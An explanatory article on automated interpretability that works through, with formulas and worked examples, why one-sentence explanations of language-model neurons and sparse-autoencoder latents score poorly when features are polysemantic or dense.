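# Why one-sentence explanations score poorly on polysemantic and dense features of language models

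## How a one-sentence explanation is written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the internal parts of a language model respond to. A researcher picks one part of a network, collects texts on which it is strongly active, and has a language model write a short description of what activates it. A second model then predicts, from the description alone, how active the part will be on each word of other texts. The better those predictions match the real activity, the higher the description scores. People used to do this work by hand, and OpenAI's reason for automating it was that manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

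Most of the descriptions in the first large trial scored poorly. Parts of a model that respond to several unrelated things, or that are active on a large share of all text, are hard to describe in one sentence. Finding the cause of a low score takes some care because the scoring procedure has several steps, and each can go wrong.

### Neurons, latents and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer in the network. For each token, it outputs a single number, called its activation. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model that served as the first large test case, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

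Neurons turn out to be awkward things to describe. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the usual explanation, which goes by the name of superposition: a language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so several concepts end up sharing a neuron. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull them apart. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers that the model holds at some layer for token $x$. The SAE's encoder computes

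$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

and its decoder rebuilds the original from the result:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each of the $m$ dictionary entries, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction the SAE uses on token $x$. The dictionary has many more entries than the space it describes has dimensions ($m \gg d_{\text{in}}$), but training penalizes the SAE for using many entries at once, so most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero on any one token.

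A latent is a dictionary entry with its own activation on each token. Researchers hope each latent stands for one concept. The same methods for writing and scoring descriptions work for neurons and latents, because both give one number per token, so "feature" here means either one.

A trigger is a kind of input that makes a feature fire, and a feature is polysemantic when it has several unrelated triggers. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical example of a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. A feature with one coherent trigger is monosemantic.

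Density, a separate property, is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. For most features it is tiny. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a latent that mainly promotes forms of the word "record" in its model's output. Its density is 0.064%, or about one token in 1,560. Researchers generally call a feature dense when it fires on more than 10% of tokens, though the threshold varies between studies. For example, a latent that tracks position and fires on the first 20 tokens of every 128-token excerpt, whatever those tokens are, would have a density of about 16%. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that language models do contain units that respond purely to position.

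A latent can be polysemantic or dense without being both. In Zhang and Wang's example, the Socrates and Los Angeles latent is polysemantic but very sparse, firing on roughly 0.01% of tokens. The position latent is dense but has a single trigger that one short sentence can describe.

### From excerpts to predictions

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 2023) introduced the procedure. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which wrote the descriptions, and the simulator, which predicted activations from them.

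*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activations on any single token. (*Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 texts and the top 20 instead.) The explainer's only information about the neuron comes from these excerpts, so its description will miss any trigger that never produces one of the strongest activations.

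Raw activations have arbitrary units that differ between neurons. Before showing them to GPT-4, the procedure sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to a range from 0 to 10, and converts each to a whole number. This makes neurons comparable but loses some detail. Zhang and Wang object that the neuron's maximum sets the scale, so a single outlier compresses the other values into a narrow range. If a neuron once reaches 50 but normally fires at 4, its normal firing becomes 0 or 1.

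The explainer then receives the excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its whole-number activation beside it. When a neuron is active on fewer than 20% of the tokens shown, the prompt can also include a second list with the zeros removed, which makes the pattern easier to spot. Prompts for dense features don't include this second list. After a few worked examples from other neurons, GPT-4 completes a sentence that starts "this neuron activates for". The instructions call for a single sentence that doesn't list examples of words.

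GPT-4 then simulates the feature's activations. It receives the sentence and some excerpts without their activations, and for each token it assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The predicted activation is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. For example, a 10% chance of 0, a 70% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 2 give a prediction of 1.1. The standard prompt also includes a statement that most activations will be 0, which is accurate for the "record" latent but misleading for a feature that fires on nearly every token.

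### The correlation score

The last step compares the predictions with the truth. Number all the tokens in all the test excerpts from 1 to $N$, let $a_t$ be the real activation on token $t$, and let $\hat{a}_t$ be the predicted one. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N} (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{N} (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{N} (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

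A bar marks an average over all $N$ tokens. The numerator grows when the two series are above and below their averages on the same tokens. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose a feature responds to the word "record", and the explainer describes it as "the word 'record' and its plural". The test text is the eight-token sentence "The old record store sold rare records cheaply". The real activations average 1 and the predictions average 2.

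| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus average | Predicted minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| old | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| record | 4 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| store | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| sold | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| rare | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| records | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| cheaply | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The products add up to 41. The squared deviations add up to 18 for the real values and 98 for the predictions, so the score is $41/\sqrt{18 \times 98} = 41/42$, or about 0.98. The description does not cover the small activation on "store", but this barely lowers the score. If the explainer had instead written "words about shopping", and the simulator had predicted 8 on "store", 8 on "sold" and 0 elsewhere, the score would have been −0.19.

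The predictions were on a different scale from the real activations, but this did not affect the score. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, leaves $r$ unchanged. OpenAI's code relies on this. The file *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py* defines the score as the correlation of the simulator's 0-to-10 values with the raw activations, with no conversion between them. The score depends on the relative height of the predictions across tokens, so a nonlinear distortion, such as predicting 10 wherever the feature fires at all, generally changes it.

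The same file computes one correlation over the tokens of all the excerpts together, rather than scoring each excerpt and taking the average. It also allows for the score to be undefined. If the simulator predicts the same value on every token, whether 0 or 10, the predictions don't vary, so the correlation's denominator is zero. A true description such as "this feature is always on" can therefore get no score, because it can lead the simulator to predict 10 on every token.

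Correlation was the cheap substitute for a test that Bills and colleagues regarded as the gold standard, called ablation scoring. In that test the researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL is running, and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x))\big]}.$$

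Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $n{=}s(x)$ means that neuron $n$ takes the simulated values, $n{=}\mu$ means that it always takes its average value, and AvgJSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over tokens) measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. The score is 1 if the model's output with the simulated values matches its normal output, and 0 if the simulated values do no better than the constant average. Running this test for every neuron took too much compute, but the team found that the correlation score tracked it reasonably well. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, in case those explanations contained wording that helped GPT-4 simulate the neuron but meant nothing to a human reader.

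### What happened on GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, the explanation captured more than half of the variance in the activations. This corresponds to a score above about 0.71, because variance captured is roughly the square of the correlation. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

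A typical score was far below those thresholds. Chen sampled 400 of the neurons in 2026 and found that GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the tenth layer, an early one. Correlations of this size account for under 3% of the variance. The test was also fairly generous, because it included some of each neuron's top-activating excerpts alongside random text, and an explanation written from such excerpts is likely to fit them best.

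These GPT-4 figures are dated, but researchers still use the procedure and have extended it from neurons to SAE latents. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) applied it to 1,000 latents from each SAE it compared, with Google's Gemini Flash as both explainer and simulator and the same scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes a 0-to-10 prediction, scored by Pearson correlation, among its four metrics.

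### Two readings of a low score

OpenAI suggested two reasons why a neuron might be hard to describe briefly. It might be highly polysemantic, representing many distinct concepts, or it might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for.

A polysemantic feature is hard to tell apart from a feature for a single idea that has no common name. For example, a feature might fire wherever a list has been introduced but has not yet started. Its top-activating excerpts might include a recipe just before the ingredients, a lawyer's "the following", a colon in a manual and a speaker announcing four reasons. These excerpts share one idea, but English has no ready name for it. An explainer working from five excerpts may well miss it, and someone skimming them could easily conclude that the triggers are unrelated.

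Both of OpenAI's readings attribute the low scores to the neuron. Lee and colleagues attributed the same scores partly to the neuron and partly to the method, which they thought was missing some of the neurons' real roles. They tested one part of the method by changing how they presented the evidence to the explainer. Their simplest format showed the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, without interleaving numbers and words. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the noise. So presentation had mainly been limiting GPT-3.5, the weaker explainer. The method could still have other faults, since in every format the explainer had to write one short description of a handful of excerpts.

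Bills and colleagues ran an experiment that changed the feature instead. They started from a random direction in the model's activation space (a weighted mixture of neurons), had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. In the tenth layer, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. GPT-4 could evidently write high-scoring sentences when given a suitable feature. The result shows little beyond that, because the procedure tunes each direction to raise the score and so tends to find whatever GPT-4 already describes easily. The original neurons may still have good short descriptions that nobody has written, and this experiment can't determine whether they do.

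### One sentence is not one concept

A polysemantic feature can score well even though the explainer gets only one sentence, because that sentence can join several triggers with "or". For example, "Mentions of Socrates or of Los Angeles" perfectly describes Zhang and Wang's hypothetical latent. A simulator given this explanation would predict activity in all the right places, and the score would be as high as for a feature with a single trigger.

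An "or" in an explanation does not mean that the feature is polysemantic, and the number of conjunctions does not show how many triggers it has. Neuronpedia runs a version of OpenAI's explainer called *oai_token-act-pair*, and the page for it includes an explanation about terms related to "small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses". That explanation contains both an "and" and an "or" but names only one concept.

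Zhang and Wang conclude that the score and monosemanticity are different things. The score reflects whether an explainer can convey a feature's triggers, however many there are, so a feature with five unrelated triggers can score as well as a feature with one if the description includes all five. Zhang and Wang attribute this to explanations of unlimited length, which is a little unfair to the original procedure, because its prompt asked for one sentence and the released code stops the explainer after 60 tokens by default. But 60 tokens is enough to list many alternatives. Their own replacement allows 15 words, which is still more than enough to name both Socrates and Los Angeles.

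A low score, such as 0.15, can have several causes, so the score alone doesn't show whether the explanation or the feature is at fault. If a feature has two triggers, the explainer may have named only one, even though a sentence could name both, perhaps because the other never appeared in the top five excerpts. A feature with forty triggers has too many for any sentence of reasonable length. The simulator may also have misread a good description, or the description may be true but produce no correlation, as with a feature that is always on.

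## Why one explanation scores low on a feature with several unrelated triggers

An explanation of a feature with several unrelated triggers can score well if it names all of them. But explanations often name only one trigger, or name a category broad enough to cover every trigger but also a lot of text on which the feature does not activate. Both mistakes lower the correlation, and for a simple feature we can calculate by how much with a few lines of algebra.

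### Neurons with unrelated triggers

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add to the definition of a polysemantic neuron that its activations must also affect the model's behavior in connection with the different concepts it responds to. The simulation score cannot test this because it depends only on where the feature fires and how strongly, not on its downstream effects. Barez and colleagues also treat superposition as an unproven explanation of polysemanticity, because polysemantic neurons can appear even in networks with enough neurons to give every concept its own. The score does not depend on whether superposition is the cause.

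*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) plotted what neuron 136 of the image classifier ResNet-50 responds to at each level of activation. Snow scenes with skis, snowmobiles and sleds activate it most strongly, while dogs and dog-like animals activate it more weakly. Snow and dogs do appear together in pictures of sled dogs, so calling them unrelated is a judgment call. Neuron 140 in the same layer also responds to different things at different levels, but they are all kinds of bird, so one word covers them. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched for concepts using simple classifiers that read only a few neurons at a time, and found clear examples of neurons with a single meaning and of concepts that share neurons.

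In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to count a neuron's triggers. They sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, and collected the 25 sentence openings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average.

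Two patterns in this count can reflect the same trigger. For one neuron that Geva and colleagues show in full, the annotator listed two patterns: text that ends with the word "press", and text about the press or news. The first covers 21 of the 25 openings, including players pressing buttons and a wrestling move called a Gorilla press. The second covers the other four, three of which also end with "press". An explanation that named only the word would therefore fit 24 of the 25 openings. The count may also leave out real triggers, because between 20% and 35% of the openings across the study fit no pattern and the annotators saw only each neuron's strongest activations.

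Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, automated a similar count for newer models. They had a language model write a long description of each neuron, split it into separate conditions and grouped the similar ones. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The long descriptions deliberately included every plausible cue, which may have raised these numbers. Still, both counts suggest that a typical neuron has a handful of triggers, few enough to list in one sentence.

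### Naming too few triggers

Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and outputs 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The explanation names some of its triggers, which occur on a share $q$ of tokens. The simulator predicts 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere.

Each predicted 1 falls on a token where the feature really fires, so the product of the prediction and the real activation is 1 on a share $q$ of tokens. The covariance is the average of this product minus the product of the two averages, or $q - pq = q(1-p)$. A series that equals 1 on a share $p$ of tokens and 0 elsewhere has variance $p(1-p)$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the score:

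$$r = \frac{q(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

Suppose the feature has two triggers, each on 1% of tokens, and the explanation names one. The feature then fires on a fraction $p = 0.02$ of tokens, the explanation predicts firing on a fraction $q = 0.01$, and the score is about 0.70. If the feature has five such triggers and the explanation still names one, $p$ rises to 0.05 and the score falls to about 0.44.

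| Triggers, each on 1% of tokens | Score for naming one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.20 |

When both shares are small, $(1-p)/(1-q)$ is close to 1 and the score is close to $\sqrt{q/p}$, the square root of the fraction of the feature's activity that the explanation covers. Because of the square root, an explanation that misses half of the feature's activity still scores about 0.7, which would put it among the best few percent on GPT-2 XL.

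Missed triggers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the very low scores on GPT-2 XL. If a neuron had 3.6 equal and rare triggers, as in the count by Geva and colleagues, an explanation naming one of them would score about 0.53. A neuron would need about 40 equal triggers for the score to fall to the actual average of around 0.16. The comparison is rough, because the choice of test texts changes $p$ and $q$ and because triggers differ in strength, but it suggests that many low scores have another cause too. The explanations may describe even their one trigger badly, or the simulator may wrongly predict where it occurs.

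### Strong and weak triggers

Real features fire harder on some triggers than on others. Suppose the simulator predicts the activations on the named trigger perfectly and gives 0 for everything else. If all the triggers are rare, the averages in the correlation formula are close to zero and drop out. The numerator is then the sum of the squared activations on the named trigger, because prediction and reality are equal there and the prediction is zero elsewhere. Call this sum $S_{\text{named}}$, and let $S_{\text{all}}$ be the same sum over all triggers. The score is

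$$r \approx \frac{S_{\text{named}}}{\sqrt{S_{\text{named}}}\,\sqrt{S_{\text{all}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{S_{\text{named}}}{S_{\text{all}}}}.$$

Squaring gives strong triggers a lot of weight. Suppose a feature has five triggers, each on 1% of tokens, and one activates it at 10 while the other four activate it at 2. The strong trigger contributes $10^2 = 100$ per occurrence and each weak one contributes $2^2 = 4$, so the strong trigger's share of the total is $100/116$. An explanation that names only the strong trigger scores about 0.93, even though it omits the other four. If all five triggers were equally strong, an explanation that named only one would score 0.44.

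If a feature activates at 10 on one trigger and at 2 on another that is equally common, an explanation that names only the weaker trigger scores about 0.19. A weak trigger can count as much as a strong one if it is common enough, but a trigger with a fifth of the strength has to occur 25 times as often.

An explanation can therefore score high while missing most of a feature's triggers. Whether that matters depends on how much the weaker activations affect the network, and Oikarinen and Weng have some evidence that they affect it a lot. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the classifier's accuracy and loss on every test image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. These figures come from an image model, and language models may differ, but they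 are a reason not to dismiss neuron 136's response to dogs as noise.

### Naming too broad a category

Now suppose the explanation names a category that includes all of the feature's triggers and much else besides. The feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens and the category covers a larger share $s$. Correlation treats predictions and real activations alike, so the formula is the same as before with the roles exchanged:

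$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-s)}{s(1-p)}}$$

If the feature fires on 2% of tokens and the category covers 20%, the score is about 0.29. For rare features, the score is about 0.7 whether the category is twice as large as it should be or leaves out half of the activity.

Explanations can be too broad even when a feature has a single trigger. According to the contribution notes for the paper by Bills and colleagues, one researcher discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were overly broad. If a neuron fires on "stop" only after words such as "don't" or "won't", and one "stop" in five follows such a word, the explanation "the word 'stop'" would score about 0.45. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that random test texts are a weak check on this kind of mistake.

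In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested how well OpenAI's explanations predict when neurons fire. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that mention a certain concept and on no others. One measure was precision, the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. Even among the best-scored 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons, precision was only 0.64, so more than a third of the texts that fit an explanation did not activate its neuron.

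An explanation can also be too broad and too narrow at once. Recall is the counterpart of precision: the share of the feature's activity that the explanation covers. For a rare on/off feature the score is approximately

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}.$$

An explanation that names a vague theme would score about 0.22 if it covered half of a feature's activity and were right about one in ten of the tokens where it predicts activity. Vague explanations like this are a more plausible cause of the low scores on GPT-2 XL than neurons with 40 triggers.

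Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether scoring methods penalize explanations that are too specific or too generic. They used units in vision and language models whose matching concept they had identified, and started with labels marking where that concept really occurs. In one test, they deleted half of the labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too specific. In the other, they added random labels until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too generic. Correlation dropped noticeably for 99.4% of units in the first test and 99.9% in the second. Precision dropped for only 46% of units when they deleted labels, and recall never dropped when they added them. A partial or over-broad explanation should therefore get a low score, but the score alone does not show which of the two mistakes caused it.

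### Why a single theme forces a choice

Oikarinen and colleagues model a polysemantic feature as an "or" of several concepts. Their motivating example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They give the precision and recall of four explanations, and the correlations come from the formulas above.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
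|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | undefined |

The explanation "animal" fits all six pictures, so its predictions never vary and have no correlation. The explanation "pet" predicts all six pictures correctly because English happens to have a word that covers dogs and cats but not bears.

If the neuron instead fires on dogs and flamingos, it is still active on three of the six pictures, and "dog" still scores 0.71. But there is no longer a narrow category like "pet" that fits. The narrowest everyday category that includes both is "animal", which is useless here because it also includes the bear and the monkey. An explainer looking for one theme has to either leave out the flamingo or include those two. "Dogs or flamingos" avoids both mistakes and scores 1.

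Oikarinen and Weng describe the task of OpenAI's explainer as finding what a feature's top-activating excerpts have in common. This task doesn't suit a feature with unrelated triggers, because the excerpts may have nothing in common except that they activate the feature.

The number of triggers determines which of the two mistakes lowers the score less. With two triggers on 1% of tokens each, naming a category that includes both scores higher than naming one trigger only if the category covers less than about 4% of all tokens. Unrelated triggers seldom fit into a category that narrow, so naming one trigger is usually better. With five triggers, the limit rises to about 22%. If nouns made up 20% of tokens and all five triggers were nouns, the explanation "nouns" would score 0.46, slightly more than the 0.44 for naming one trigger correctly. Someone who wanted to know what the feature does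 would learn far more from the lower-scoring explanation. Choosing explanations by score can therefore favor vague ones, at least for features with many triggers.

An incomplete list of triggers can still raise the score. For the feature with five equal triggers, naming two gives about 0.62 and naming four gives 0.89.

### What the explainer gets to see

Even an explainer that is allowed to list several triggers may be shown only one, because the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly tend to come mostly from one of them. If two triggers were equally strong, and each excerpt were equally likely to show either, five excerpts would include both in 15 of 16 cases.

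Even a small difference in strength can keep one trigger out of the explainer's examples. Suppose trigger A's activations average 10 and trigger B's average 9, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each trigger occurs on 1% of tokens. In OpenAI's sample of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, each would occur about 38,400 times. A's five strongest activations will typically be above about 13.6, and there is only about a 6% chance that any of B's will be that high. The explainer will therefore almost always see five examples of A. Yet B accounts for 45% of the squared activation, and an explanation that names only A would score about 0.74.

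Showing more excerpts helps only slowly. Even with the top 20 in this example, the chance of seeing B at least once is only around 30%. A single odd excerpt among 20 is easy to dismiss as noise, and it would not count as a pattern by the standard Geva and colleagues set their annotators. The same effect appears in neuron 136 of ResNet-50, where Oikarinen and Weng found that earlier methods, which focus on the strongest activations, described the snow but not the dogs.

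When the top examples do show different triggers, the explainer is more likely to make the opposite mistake and describe the feature too broadly. For one feature on Neuronpedia, the top texts include medical research, a question about a zip archive, a shooting event and a person's name. The explainer wrote that the texts were diverse but still looked for a common thread. Its explanation was "specific introductory tokens or abbreviations" and the text that commonly follows them, which fits a great deal of ordinary writing. According to Liu and colleagues, forcing a single description onto a neuron usually produces vague generalizations like this. Their system and the one in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) write several descriptions for each feature instead.

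Bills and colleagues raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to its explanation, checking how the neuron responded to them, and revising the explanation. This works well for catching an explanation that is too broad. If the explanation is "the word 'stop'", testing a few new sentences that contain "stop" will show that the neuron doesn't respond to most of them. The method is much less likely to find a missing trigger. Someone testing the explanation "snow and skiing" would try pictures of snow without skis, or of skis in a shop, but would have no reason to try a picture of a dog, even if dogs also activated the neuron.

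## Why scores fall when a feature fires on most tokens

Listing more triggers does not help with every low-scoring feature. A hypothetical latent that counts tokens outputs 0 on the first token of a 128-token text, 1 on the second, and so on up to 127. The explanation "fires on every token after the first" is right about every token but scores only 0.15. The explanation "activation grows steadily from the start of the text to the end" scores 1 if the simulator follows it exactly.

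This latent isn't polysemantic, and both explanations are short, but only the better one describes how strongly the latent fires. Much of explaining a sparse feature is identifying where it fires, but a very dense feature fires on nearly every token, so almost all of the variation is in how strongly it fires.

### The limit on an on/off explanation

Suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and its activations on those tokens have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Suppose also that the explanation lets the simulator predict exactly which tokens the feature fires on, but not how strongly. The simulator then predicts 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere.

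The product of prediction and activation averages $pm$. The predictions average $p$ and the activations average $pm$, so the covariance is $pm - p \cdot pm = p(1-p)m$. The predictions have variance $p(1-p)$. The activations have an average square of $p(s^2+m^2)$, and subtracting the squared average $p^2m^2$ leaves a variance of $p(1-p)m^2 + ps^2$. The score is therefore

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)m}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)m^2 + ps^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-p)m^2}{s^2 + (1-p)m^2}}.$$

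The variance of the activations is the sum of $p(1-p)m^2$, which comes from the difference between firing and not firing, and $ps^2$, which comes from differences in strength among the tokens where the feature fires. An on/off explanation can account only for the first term, whose share of the variance shrinks as the feature gets denser.

| Density | Limit if $s = m/2$ | Limit if $s = m$ |
|---|---|---|
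| 1% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The limit hardly changes between densities of 1% and 10%, even though 10% is the usual threshold for calling a latent dense. At 50%, it is still at least 0.58. If latents with densities between 10% and 50% score around 0.2, something else must also be wrong with their explanations.

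If a latent always fires at the same strength ($s = 0$), the limit is 1 at every density below 100%. Such a latent can still get a perfect score even if it fires on the first 20 tokens of each excerpt.

The limit also applies only to explanations that treat all firing tokens alike. For example, the activations of the feature with 95% density and $s = m$ might follow an exponential distribution, with many weak values and a few strong ones. An explanation that picked out the half of all tokens with the strongest activations would then score about 0.69 instead of 0.22, even though it would wrongly imply that the feature is off on 45% of tokens. For a very dense feature, "fires most on X" is a much better kind of explanation than "fires on X".

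### A true explanation that earns nothing

At 100% density the formula no longer applies, and the true explanation "fires on every token" gets no score if the simulator's predictions are constant. The predictions are probability-weighted averages, though, so they are unlikely to be identical. GPT-4 might predict 9.8 on most words and 9.6 on punctuation. Correlation ignores scale, so this difference of 0.2 counts as much as a difference of 10 would. The score then depends entirely on whether the feature happens to be slightly weaker on punctuation.

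The explanation "Fires on almost every token" has nearly the same problem. It doesn't identify the tokens where the feature is inactive, so it gives the simulator no basis for predicting lower activations on them, and the expected score is about zero. If a feature with $s = m$ fires on 99% of tokens, an explanation that identified the remaining 1% could score 0.10.

Predictions unrelated to a feature's activations have an expected Pearson correlation of zero with them, however often the feature fires. Zhang and Wang are therefore wrong to write that, for features active on more than 90% of tokens, even random predictions correlate highly with the real activations by chance. Their claim would be right for a yes/no test, in which someone who always answers "fires" is nearly always correct. Yes/no tests therefore tend to score such features too high, while simulation scoring tends to score them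 too low.

### What the explainer sees of a graded feature

An explainer can't describe a range of activation strengths if its examples all come from one end of that range. Suppose a latent tracks how formal a text is, with an output of 2 throughout casual messages, 5 throughout news articles and 9 throughout legal contracts. The five top-activating excerpts will all be contracts, so the explainer will probably write "legal contracts". If contracts make up 1% of tokens and the rest are split equally between messages and news, that explanation scores 0.34 on random text. An explanation that mentioned formality could score close to 1.

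The counting latent would be easier to explain, because OpenAI's explainer is given the activation on every token of each excerpt, and those values would climb as the excerpt goes on. The top excerpts are most misleading when a feature's activation strength varies between texts but stays roughly level within each one.

Something similar happens with ordinary latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that its explanations tended to have higher precision than recall. It attributes this to writing the explanations from top-activating examples but testing them on a broader set that included weaker ones. EleutherAI's system instead gives the explainer examples from every part of a latent's activation range. According to Zhang and Wang, EleutherAI found that top examples alone led to explanations that were too narrow, while uniformly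 sampled examples led to ones that were too broad.

Outliers lower scores further, because the feature's maximum activation sets the 0-to-10 scale that the explainer is given. Suppose a feature's ordinary activations are spread evenly between 2 and 6. Without an outlier, they become whole numbers from 3 to 10, but if the feature reaches 50 on one token, that token becomes 10 and the ordinary activations all become 0 or 1. The explainer's input then shows little of the variation among ordinary activations, and those rounded to 0 look the same as tokens on which the feature doesn't fire at all.

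The score uses the raw activations, so the rounding doesn't directly affect it, but the outlier does. If a test set of ten 64-token excerpts includes that one token, the token accounts for 71% of the total variance. An explanation that predicts only the outlier scores 0.84, while one that perfectly predicts the other 639 tokens but predicts an average activation on the outlier scores 0.54. The outlier therefore makes the ordinary variation hard to see and reduces how much describing it can raise the score.

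Even without outliers, some scoring methods don't detect when an explanation gets the strength of activation wrong. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features with three levels of activation (high, middle and zero). For each one they wrote a correct explanation and a second that swapped the high and middle levels. Predicting activations on a coarse numerical scale gave the correct explanation the higher score for 67 of the 80 features. Methods that only test whether a text activates the feature did so for 22 at most, while their own ranking test did so for all 80. These features had clearly separated levels, so 67 may be optimistic for real latents with long tails.

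### One graded quantity or many pooled triggers

A feature can also be dense because it fires on many unrelated triggers. Forty triggers, each on a different 1% of tokens, give a density of 40%. If all forty activate the feature equally, then $s = 0$ and a complete list would score 1, but an explanation that names one trigger scores about 0.12. Listing more triggers would therefore improve the explanation. For the formality latent, listing more kinds of document would only be a clumsy substitute for a single phrase about degree.

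Activation data can help tell these cases apart before anyone writes an explanation. The limit derived above depends only on $p$, $m$ and $s$, which a researcher can measure directly. If the limit is close to 1, strength hardly matters, and a low score means the explanation is wrong about where the feature fires. If the limit is low, a good explanation has to cover strength. The limit alone can't distinguish the cases, though, because pooled triggers can also differ in strength, as snow and dogs do for neuron 136 of ResNet-50.

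A more telling check is to group the firing tokens by the kind of text they occur in and compare activation strengths within each group. If the feature pools several triggers, each group should have its own typical strength, with many non-firing tokens in between. If the feature tracks a graded quantity, the strengths should spread continuously, and the same property should explain their order both within and between groups. For example, a stiffly worded message should activate the formality latent more than a chatty one.

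Many dense latents also have an opposite partner. A latent's output can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most latents active on more than 10% of tokens have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested for such pairs by multiplying the similarity of two latents' encoder directions by the similarity of their decoder directions. The product is close to 1 when both pairs of directions are nearly opposite. For most latents active on more than 30% of tokens, the product with some other latent exceeded 0.9.

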